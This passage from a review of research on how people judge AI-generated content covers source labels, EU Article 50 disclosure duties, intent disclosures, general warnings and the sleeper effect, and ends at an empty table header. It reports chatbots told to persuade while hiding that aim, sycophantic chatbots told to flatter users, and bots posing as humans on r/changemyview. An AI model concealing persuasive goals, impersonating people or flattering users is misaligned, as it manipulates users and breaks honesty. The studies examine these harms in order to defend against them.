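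Lateral reading works well against AI-generated pages, because a page has little chance to persuade a reader who has already left it. But it fails if the operator has also faked what the reader will find elsewhere. If Media Checkup had had a website, someone investigating 24hr Nation would have found a glowing report there. The reader has to keep searching until she reaches a source she knew beforehand.

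Chatbot answers are harder to investigate because there may be no publisher to look up. *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* (Bailey, 2025) argues that search results prompt people to open several sources and compare them, whereas a chatbot merges everything into one answer that seems sufficient. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) adds that citations only partly solve this, because a fabricated reference looks exactly like a real one. It cites a check of research proposals that an advanced model drafted without consulting the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references did not exist.

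A reader can still pick the claim her decision depends on, find the person or organisation that first made it, and judge them in the usual way. She can't leave the final judgement to a second chatbot, an approach Kubsch calls self-defeating.

### Whether natural caution still works

Most people rely on a quick sense of whom to believe rather than following a procedure every time they read something. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues named this sense *epistemic vigilance* in 2010. In Kubsch's version of the theory, people automatically check every message against what they already know and how trustworthy its source seems. They examine a message closely only if this check raises enough doubt. Some of this is well established. In reading experiments, for example, people slow down at sentences that contradict what they know, even when the task requires them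 to ignore the contradiction.

Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The right answer is that some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound as it deforms against the floor. If the AI says that each bounce uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject the answer at once. But the AI might say that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy. This is also wrong, because the ball regains on the way down all the kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up. A student may notice that the answer doesn't quite fit and still accept it because it sounds like physics.

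In 2020, Mercier argued from the same theory that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch agrees about human speakers, whose reputations eventually suffer if they sound confident and are wrong. He thinks people's ability to judge speakers is still intact, but the cues it relies on are unreliable with AI, because developers train models towards answers that people like, and people like fluency and confidence. The model therefore sounds like a competent speaker even when it is wrong, and it risks nothing on that particular claim.

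Kubsch thinks that readers with no real speaker to assess imagine one from the style of the answer. A reader who thinks of science as technical and certain will imagine an expert who must not be questioned. A reader whose community has been harmed by scientists may imagine someone untrustworthy and reject a correct answer without considering it.

Kubsch has not tested his theory, but it fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people could not tell when an AI persuader was making inaccurate claims, though they may simply have known too little about the topics. He challenges source filtering by arguing that if the source offers nothing real to assess, people have to judge the content of what an AI tells them.

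That goes too far in two ways. First, a reader has some basis for trusting one model more than another, much as she might trust one brand of thermometer, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have reputations and customers to lose, and outsiders can measure how often their models are wrong about medicine or law. This helps little with a bot whose operator she doesn't know. Second, laypeople often can't judge the content. Kubsch recognises this, and advises people to take a claim they can't assess to someone who can, or to leave the question open. Choosing that person is also source filtering, but the source is a human being who has something to lose.

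### What people do with information about the source

Experiments suggest that people often rely on source labels when they don't need to. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 short comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same one of four labels on every comment or no labels. The comments were the same in every condition, and humans had written all of them with AI assistance. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

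| Label | Logic of the fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Ratings of the sound comments averaged 3.84 and hardly varied with the label. Participants therefore rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones when there was no label, but only about half a point above them when they thought a human was the main author. In those conditions they also spent about three minutes less on the task, and were just as confident in their answers.

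People were no more critical with the label "AI" than with no label, but they were much less critical with the label "human". An operator who passes a bot off as a person can therefore get away with worse reasoning.

The participants could see each comment's whole argument, so by Yudkowsky's screening-off principle, its author should not have affected how logical they thought it was. But they seem to have trusted the author instead of checking the argument. Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to three language models, and the labels made almost no difference to their ratings. However, even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated sound comments only about 1.2 points higher than fallacious ones, a smaller gap than people showed without a label.

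The comments were short and on fairly neutral topics, and fallacies are presumably rarer in ordinary reading. The participants had also just read an introduction to fallacies, which should have made them more careful than usual, so the effect of the human label is more striking.

The credibility of an unfamiliar source seems to matter much less when people give their opinions on policy. After building up or damaging 24hr Nation's reputation, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess had participants read opinion pieces from its editorial board. One supported "short-time work", in which the state tops up employees' pay when companies reduce their hours. The piece had no detectable effect on readers' views at first and a small one about a week later, and the site's reputation made no clear difference either time.

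The results on tariffs gave more support to the idea that credibility persuades. On a five-point scale, an article in favour of tariffs moved readers 0.18 points against them when they knew nothing about the site, but 0.38 points in favour when they had seen the good reviews. An article defending gun rights showed a similar pattern, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the participants. Even the bad reviews seemed to make the tariff article more persuasive. Perhaps any information about the site made it feel familiar, and this familiarity explained part of the effect.

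Arceneaux (2025) reports in *Popularity or Partisanship* that neither teenagers nor adults found tweets more credible when they came from news organisations or had more signs of popularity. Neither feature changed their views on policy.

Experiments with real outlets are harder to interpret because people may trust a newspaper either because its reporting is good or because it favors their side. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess link the first possibility to Gordon Pennycook and David Rand's work on ordinary people's ratings of news sources. To avoid this ambiguity, they invented an outlet for their experiment.

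### Trusting your own side

Hoffman's defence relied on signs that a speaker belongs to a friendly group. Such signs are appealing because they are quick to recognise and sometimes do show whose interests a speaker shares. A tenant who has no time to read a housing bill can reasonably give weight to the tenants' union's view of whether it would protect her from eviction, because the union wants what she wants and would lose members if it misled her. But their shared interest is no reason to trust the union on whether the bill would reduce the number of new homes, since the union may know little about that and has a reason to prefer one answer.

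Affiliation also strongly influences what people believe. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess note that the evidence for source effects is much stronger for politicians, whether from the reader's own party or the other one, than for news organisations. People therefore respond most to a cue that is a poor guide to competence.

However, *Can Leaders Persuade?* found that people respond to a leader's words as well as to who the leader is. The experiment used speeches for and against immigration by both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, along with versions recorded by an actor, to separate the two effects. The leaders persuaded people when they gave messages that listeners didn't expect from them. This is a sensible way to use affiliation, because a politician who argues against his own side's usual position probably has a reason other than loyalty, much like a drug company that publishes bad news about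 its own drug. But this reasoning fails if the speaker's identity is invented, as it was with the bots on r/changemyview.

Trust can also make one person's opinion look like a group's consensus. *The problem of graceful deference*, an essay by Tsvi, who writes about AI risk, describes this happening among people trying to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them deferred to Yudkowsky, whom Tsvi considers the best strategic thinker on the subject. Tsvi believes that, as a result, the group put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build such systems. When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he gave a chain of technical reasons. He now wishes he had begun by saying he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was.

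Wei Dai replied in the comments that Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious to him at the time, and that people who meant to spend their careers on the problem could have become experts and judged for themselves. Tsvi answered that he too wants people to defer less, but that everyone has to defer on most questions.

Dai's advice is better for specialists, while Tsvi's is more useful to everyone else. Tsvi asks people who defer to say so. In Goldman's terms, listeners can then distinguish followers from people who reached the view independently. If forty members of a group support a plan and thirty-eight say they are relying on the same person, a listener can examine that person's reasons and has at most three opinions to weigh instead of forty.

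## Discounting what an AI says once you know it is an AI or wants to persuade you

Source filtering protects a listener only if she gives an argument less weight after learning who made it. Experimenters have tested whether people do this with AI by showing them the same message, or the same chatbot, with different notices. An *identity label* identifies a message or speaker only as AI. An *intent disclosure* reveals what a speaker or system has been set up to persuade people of. In most of these experiments, identity labels hardly reduced persuasion, while intent disclosures reduced it by a quarter to a half.

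### Labels on written messages

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked each of 1,601 Americans in July 2024 about one of four policies on which few people have strong views, such as paying college athletes or importing prescription drugs. Each participant then read a message supporting the policy, written by GPT-4o and corrected by the researchers for factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

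The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no author, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. If the label protected people at all, it removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The shift was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that chance could explain. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain why it made so little difference. The labels made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

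The wording may have weakened the test, since "expert" can add as much authority as "AI" takes away. Gallegos and colleagues, who published the study in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, also point out that their messages relied on evidence and logic, which people may find credible whatever their source. A label might weaken a moving personal story more, because a machine has no illness or childhood to report.

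Labeling a text as AI-generated affects what people think of it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning about the policy, but they supported the policy about as much as readers who saw no label. The label might have had more effect at the top, before people had read the case for the policy.

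Wang and colleagues also expected the label to have a larger negative effect on people who had first read about generative AI and its use in news articles. Instead, this information reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy. In mid-2024 about half the public had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so part of the label's effect may have come from unfamiliarity and could shrink as people get used to the technology.

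Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image lowered people's belief in its implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a photograph is evidence only if a camera was there, and people who see the label learn that the scene may never have happened. A label weakens a written argument less, since readers can still check its statistics or follow its reasoning.

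### Conversations in which people took the AI for a human

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that describing an AI as an "expert" made no significant difference to how much it persuaded people in conversation. A label might matter more there because people respond to a partner as well as to a text. The researchers asked 955 people to name a conspiracy theory they believed, or some other belief that experts reject. GPT-4o, described to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", then argued against the belief for two rounds. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs.

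Among people given the "expert" description, 45% clearly wrote about a human in their comments afterwards, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who had detected the AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, a measure of how much better one statistical model fits the data than another, of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. However, the worse-fitting model had six extra terms, covering the chatbot's tone and various combinations as well as the label, so this number does not measure the evidence about the label alone.

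*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar procedure and got a different result. Its 554 participants, from Britain and the United States, disliked the Covid-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, although the researchers had expected the AI label to help because people would see a machine as neutral.

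The size of this gap is doubtful. The researchers excluded 87 people, roughly a third of those told that their partner was human, because they doubted it. The AI group had no such people to exclude. If the conversation had not changed those 87 people's views at all, including them would have made the average fall in the human group a little under 9 points, and chance could explain the remaining difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment, or that they care more about who is speaking when the subject is health.

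Goel (2025) also found in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that people changed their false beliefs more when they thought ChatGPT was a human expert. Telling them it was ChatGPT made no difference.

An AI sometimes gains some persuasiveness by posing as a human and loses little by admitting that it is an AI, as in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. If that is right, identity labels are useful mainly because they stop AIs from gaining credibility by posing as doctors or journalists.

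Earlier research also suggests that human and AI speakers differ little on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in how much they changed attitudes, though AI had less influence on what people intended to do.

People seem to expect AI labels to matter much more than this. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) showed 199 British adults a dialogue in which Diane passes Robert advice about an invented stomach drug, and asked them how likely Robert was to take it. The average answer was 77 out of 100 when the advice came from a doctor, 71 when it came from an ordinary citizen and 56 when it came from an AI. Karabelnicoff and Madsen's participants were also predicting another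 person's reaction when they thought a ChatGPT notice made an email less persuasive. Readers who feel sure they would discount a labelled message may therefore be wrong.

### What European law requires

Identity labels are now law in the European Union. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, from the EU AI Act, contains several duties:

- Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people know, from the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. They need not do this if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.
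- Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Organisations that use emotion recognition, or that sort people by their biometric data, must tell the people concerned.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

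According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, these rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until December to add the machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rules exempt people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

None of this requires a chatbot's operator to say what the chatbot is trying to persuade people of. The European Commission expects the notice about AI to help people calibrate their trust, and experiments can test whether it does. Gallegos and Wang's studies most closely match the duty to label text. That duty has a large gap, because a campaign can avoid the label by having an editor review and approve each article.

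### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the reasoning behind the chatbot duty in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. They ran it in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They reused the method of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments and 60 of the policy issues on which AI had been relatively persuasive.

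Each participant rated their agreement with a policy, talked with a chatbot for two to six turns, and rated their agreement again. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal.

The groups differed only in the notice they saw. One group saw none. Another saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout. The third saw the same label, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to the notice.

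| Notice | Participants | Average attitude shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| Identity label | 494 | 13.1 |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjusting for differences between the issues, the researchers found that the identity label changed persuasion by only 0.06 points. They had decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and the data rule out a larger one. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

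The label failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. It gave them no new information, since 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. A chatbot this recognisable might not need a notice under the law's exception for obvious cases, although the European Commission wants companies to apply that exception narrowly. The result is weak evidence of how a label would affect readers of a convincing fake person on a forum, because most of them would learn from the label that they were reading an AI.

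It is less clear which part of the intent disclosure worked. Everyone already knew that a campaign for the policy was behind the chatbot. The people who saw the disclosure also learned the chatbot's exact instructions and that it was supposed to hide its aim. Learning that someone meant to deceive you is a good reason to distrust them, so an honest campaign that disclosed its purpose might lose less influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say they can estimate only the effect of the disclosure as a whole.

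Some participants may also have given answers that did not reflect their actual views. A person who has just read that a chatbot is trying to manipulate her may not want to admit that it succeeded. The experiment did not measure behaviour, such as donations, which could have tested this.

The disclosure weakened the argument, and it also led people to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against it. Campaigns therefore have good reason not to disclose their chatbots' instructions unless the law requires it.

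### Warning people about AI in general

A warning may not need to describe the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short general notice. It warned that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, that they can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

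In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers used a single measure that combined four attitude questions with a choice between two charities, one opposed to gentrification and one in favour of zoning reform. A warning reduced the shift on this measure by 1.8 points (interval 0.7 to 2.9).

In the other experiment, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A longer version, which also said which way the chatbot would argue, reduced it by 3.5 points. The two versions did not differ significantly, but each group had only about 400 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of two points.

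Across both experiments, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (interval: 37 to 60%). Trust in generative AI in general fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a change that could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand conclude that the warning protected people from political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general.

The 48% reduction sounds less impressive in points, about two on average. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because the chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time even if nobody has argued with them. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the before-to-after change is not a clean measure of persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound, and if part of the change would have happened anyway, the warning removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

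Warnings can also work when they are misleading. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that a government's budget works like a household's. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of economists' consensus view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources on the other party's side. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

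Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder party warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, which are drops 23% and 28% smaller than without a warning. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger one. Another group read about bias in general, which AI companies try to correct, and this reduced persuasion less than either party warning did.

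Democrats read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned Republican, while Republicans read that it leaned Democratic. The two claims can't both be true of the same model, yet the warnings made people in both parties more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them. An attack on a speaker's credibility can therefore work even when it is false, and here it made people less likely to accept accurate corrections. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, these warnings also reduced trust in AI chatbots generally.

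### Why a motive matters more than an identity

Most of these researchers explain their results with *persuasion knowledge*, a theory that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. People learn how salespeople, advertisers and politicians try to influence them. When they recognise such an attempt, they reinterpret the message, seeing a friendly question as a sales technique, for example, or a striking statistic as one chosen to persuade them. They then look for counterarguments and give the message less weight.

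Psychologists call it *forewarning* when people learn that someone is about to try to persuade them. Researchers have studied its effects since at least the 1970s, and Orchinik and Rand cite this work as an inspiration for their notice. Forewarning gives people a reason to resist during the argument, when they can question it, instead of afterwards, when they may remember little of it.

On this theory, disclosing an intention to persuade has an effect only if people didn't already know about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on sponsored Facebook posts, in which a disclosure added little when the intention was already obvious. An "AI" label may tell people something new, that they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't tell them that the machine is trying to persuade them.

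The likelihood-ratio calculation gives a similar prediction. A listener who is already 98% sure that she is talking to an AI learns almost nothing from an identity label, but she can learn much more from a disclosure of its intent to persuade. In the earlier example, a convincing argument raised belief from 20% to 29% when there was a 30% chance that the speaker would have made it whether or not the claim was true. If the disclosure makes her certain that the speaker would have made the argument either way, her belief should stay at 20%.

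By that standard, the people who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure did not discount enough, since the chatbot still moved them by 6.3 points. But some of that movement may have been reasonable, because a chatbot told to defend a policy can still mention a true fact the listener had not heard. If she can check that fact, it deserves some weight no matter who supplies it.

There is some direct evidence for the theory. After the conversation, participants who had seen the intent disclosure were more aware of the persuasion attempt, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported more counterarguing and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice, so they did not resist by leaving early. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured all this after participants had given their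 final opinions, so they cannot show that counterarguing caused the resistance.

DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of conversation transcripts and judge in which one the participant argued more or was more dismissive. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive. The warning seems to have made them work harder to defend their view. This is a little different from source filtering, in which people simply give less weight to what the chatbot says. Defending a view this way helps least when people do not know enough to argue back.

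Labeling a message as AI-written might even lower people's guard. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek ran four experiments, which Walsh (2025) describes in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* Participants all read the same message against their own position on a policy, but some believed that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI were more open to the opposing view, more willing to share it or look for more information about it, and less hostile to the other side. Tormala attributes this to people seeing AI as well informed and unbiased, with no intention of persuading anyone.

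An identity label may therefore have two opposite effects. Some readers trust the text less because a machine wrote it, as Wang's readers did, while others become less wary because they think a machine has nothing to gain. If these effects roughly cancel out, that would help explain why the average effect on persuasion is so close to zero. The belief that AI has no motive also helps an operator who does have one. However, readers can be open to a view without accepting it. Ballot's participants also saw AI as less neutral than a human, so its reputation for neutrality may not last.

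*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people who thought their opponent in an online debate was an AI moved further towards its position than people who thought it was human. But this is only a correlation. People may have decided afterwards that their opponent was an AI because it had changed their minds.

### When people trust a chatbot less but follow it anyway

Some warnings change what people think of a chatbot without clearly changing its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

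The researchers showed one of three notices in a banner above the conversation, or no banner. The simplest notice said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect on anything they measured. Another warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The strongest added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But none of the notices significantly changed how much people thought they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

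The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. The confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were in the right, so the warnings could have had a small but useful effect that the experiment missed. Every participant also talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment does not show how much it influenced people in the first place.

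The contrast with the warnings about persuasion may still be real, because flattery works differently from argument. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood and cared for, and their warnings did not change that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but think this one is right about them. Another possible reason is that the banners described a bad habit rather than a motive. A person who reads that a chatbot "may agree" with her has no attempt at persuasion to resist, and she probably wants to hear that she behaved well.

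*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a much smaller study. Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets talked with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received readings of their heart rate and pupil size, and halfway through the session the researchers told them it could do so. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but it moved their opinions about as much as before. Since the announcement always came halfway through, tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings. Because ratings can fall while the effect on opinions stays about the same, a warning should be judged by its effect on people's opinions or actions, not by how much they say they trust a chatbot.

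### How much protection notices can give

The most effective notices left about half of the persuasive effect. Participants who read that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and to hide that aim moved 6.3 points towards its position. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points without any such notice, though on different issues and measured against a control group. A chatbot may therefore be about as persuasive with a warning as a professional canvasser is without one.

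The two studies with the largest reductions, by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Orchinik and Rand, are preprints that have not yet gone through peer review. Both teams preregistered their plans and used large samples, and their estimates are similar despite different countries, chatbots and notices. Both studied political opinions, which often have reasonable arguments on each side. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when a chatbot tries to change factual beliefs.

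Both teams measured opinions immediately after the conversation, when participants had read the notice only once and only minutes earlier. Someone who sees the same warning every time she opens a chatbot may soon stop reading it, as many people have with cookie notices. A general warning on every chatbot would also not show users which ones have a hidden purpose.

Participants in these experiments also had to talk to the chatbot for at least two or three exchanges. In ordinary life, a person who learns that a chatbot is meant to persuade her can end the conversation. If many people would do that, the experiments underestimate how much disclosure protects people.

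The most serious problem is that a dishonest operator will hide its purpose or lie about it. The team behind the bots on r/changemyview gave them false identities, so it would hardly have disclosed the bots' instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. They suggest following the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose them. Those rules do not cover chatbots. An auditor could compare a company's disclosure with the instructions its chatbot actually received, but this would do little about an anonymous operator running an open model on its own computer.

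Disclosure rules could even help such an operator. Once people expect persuasive chatbots to come with a notice, they may take a missing notice as a sign that nobody is trying to persuade them. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that readers may assume a human wrote any text without an identity label and trust it more, even if it is inaccurate.

A general warning has the advantage of not depending on the operator's honesty. Before asking a chatbot about an election or an investment, a reader can remind herself that somebody may have instructed it to favour one side, which is much the same information that Orchinik and Rand's participants received. These experiments did not test whether people can protect themselves by remembering this when there is no notice on the screen.

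## Whether distrust of a source lasts and reaches the claims it made

Experiments on AI warnings usually measure opinions within minutes, while people still remember the warning. Weeks later, listeners may remember an argument but forget why they doubted it. They may also distrust a speaker but still believe what he told them, or hear his argument again from someone they trust. In each case, they end up believing the claim even though they judged the speaker correctly.

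### How a distrusted message can regain its influence

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues studied how an army propaganda film affected American soldiers. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and soldiers who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. They called this the *sleeper effect*. They first proposed that people forget an untrustworthy source and remember the message. But in later experiments people could still remember the source when asked, so Hovland concluded that the link between source and message had weakened. Someone who reads a chatbot's argument for a heart supplement might remember the argument in a pharmacy a month later, but think of the chatbot only if asked where it came from.

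Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 datasets in which people received a message and a reason to discount it, usually that the source was not credible. After an average of 18 days, agreement with these messages had risen by 0.08 standard deviations, which would be two points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. However, agreement rose just as much among people who had never seen the messages. Over the same period, agreement with messages from credible sources fell by about 0.21 standard deviations. So on average, the gap between trusted and distrusted speakers narrowed because the trusted ones lost influence.

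Some experiments found that a discounted message became more persuasive over time. This is most likely when the arguments are strong enough to persuade people by themselves and the reason for doubt is strong enough to cancel them at first. In 1978, Gruder and colleagues gave people a message in favour of a four-day working week, followed by a disclaimer. At first the message had no effect, but agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. With a message about traffic rules, the disclaimer cancelled less of the initial effect, and agreement did not rise later. Albarracín (2017) also describes the effect as reliable only under certain conditions, including that the message is otherwise strong. An argument-generating system is likely to meet that condition because it is designed to produce strong messages.

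Kumkale and Albarracín also found a larger increase in persuasion among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message. Careful readers remember more of the argument, so more of it can still persuade them once their doubt about the source fades.

Whether people learn the reason for doubt before or after the message also seems to matter. In 1988, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues reported 16 experiments and a replication of Gruder's work. They found a reliable sleeper effect when people noted the important arguments, received the reason for doubt after the message, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the speaker was. They proposed that the message and the warning act like two opposing messages, and that the effect of whichever comes first lasts longer.

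Kumkale and Albarracín also found that agreement later rose more when the reason for doubt came after the message, and at least three of the studies they pooled compared both orders. In the replication by Pratkanis and colleagues, agreement later rose by 0.23 and 0.30 standard deviations for two messages when the warning came last, and fell by 0.08 when it came first. An experiment by Kumkale's team found a rise of 0.47 when it came last and a fall of 0.45 when it came first. But in a 1971 study by Weber, agreement fell with either order, and fell more when people learned about the source last. A 1984 study found large increases even though people learned about the source first. Some disagreement between studies is expected, because the groups that received a reason for doubt averaged only 27 people, too few to detect a small effect.

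Readers of r/changemyview learned about the bots after reading their comments, in some cases months after, which is the worse order. The laboratory studies can't show how well such a late warning works, because participants already had the reason for doubt when researchers first measured their opinions, soon after the message.

The effects of warnings on news stories also seem to fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) found that fake news warnings helped briefly but partisan bias returned with time. Distrust of a source can also weaken on its own. In Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess's experiment with an invented news site, only about half of the reviews' effect on trust remained after six days.

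### Keeping the belief after losing trust in the source

People often keep relying on a claim after someone has retracted it, even when they remember the retraction. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. One explanation is that people use the claim to build a mental picture of what happened, and removing it would leave a gap. For example, if a reader believes that a factory poisoned a river and then learns that the factory is innocent, she loses her only explanation for the dead fish.

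Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested when a source's credibility matters. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in a river. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said that no evidence supported this. Each man was described as either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread false information. Some participants read these descriptions just before each man's statement. Others read them only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about what they thought was going on. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before rating their agreement with the accusation.

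When people knew about the speakers beforehand, they believed the accusation more if it came from the journalist, and gave it up more readily if a journalist retracted it. When they learned the same facts afterwards, neither the accuser's credibility nor that of the person retracting the accusation had any detectable effect. People who hadn't yet been told who the accuser was believed him about as much as those who knew he was a reliable journalist.

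This is good evidence for finding out who is speaking before reading the argument. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm of learning the speaker's identity late, because the nine questions encouraged people to build on the accusation before they knew who had made it. It also used only one story, human speakers and a delay of less than an hour.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on distrust of AI as a source, with 1,223 American participants in total. Most read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone, while a control group read something harmless. ChatGPT wrote the misleading article and the researchers edited it. The byline named either ChatGPT or a human, "Alex Kennedy".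 After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics, and then their trust in AI-generated information in general.

Before reading the article, some participants read a passage explaining that AI systems reflect biased human data and can make things up. Others saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article, that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. In the second experiment, the article included invented experts and statistics, and some participants afterwards read a 77-word correction. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The table compares the result for each measure with the result for people who read only the ChatGPT article.

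| What participants also read | Trust in AI-generated information | Agreement with the article's position |
|---|---|---|
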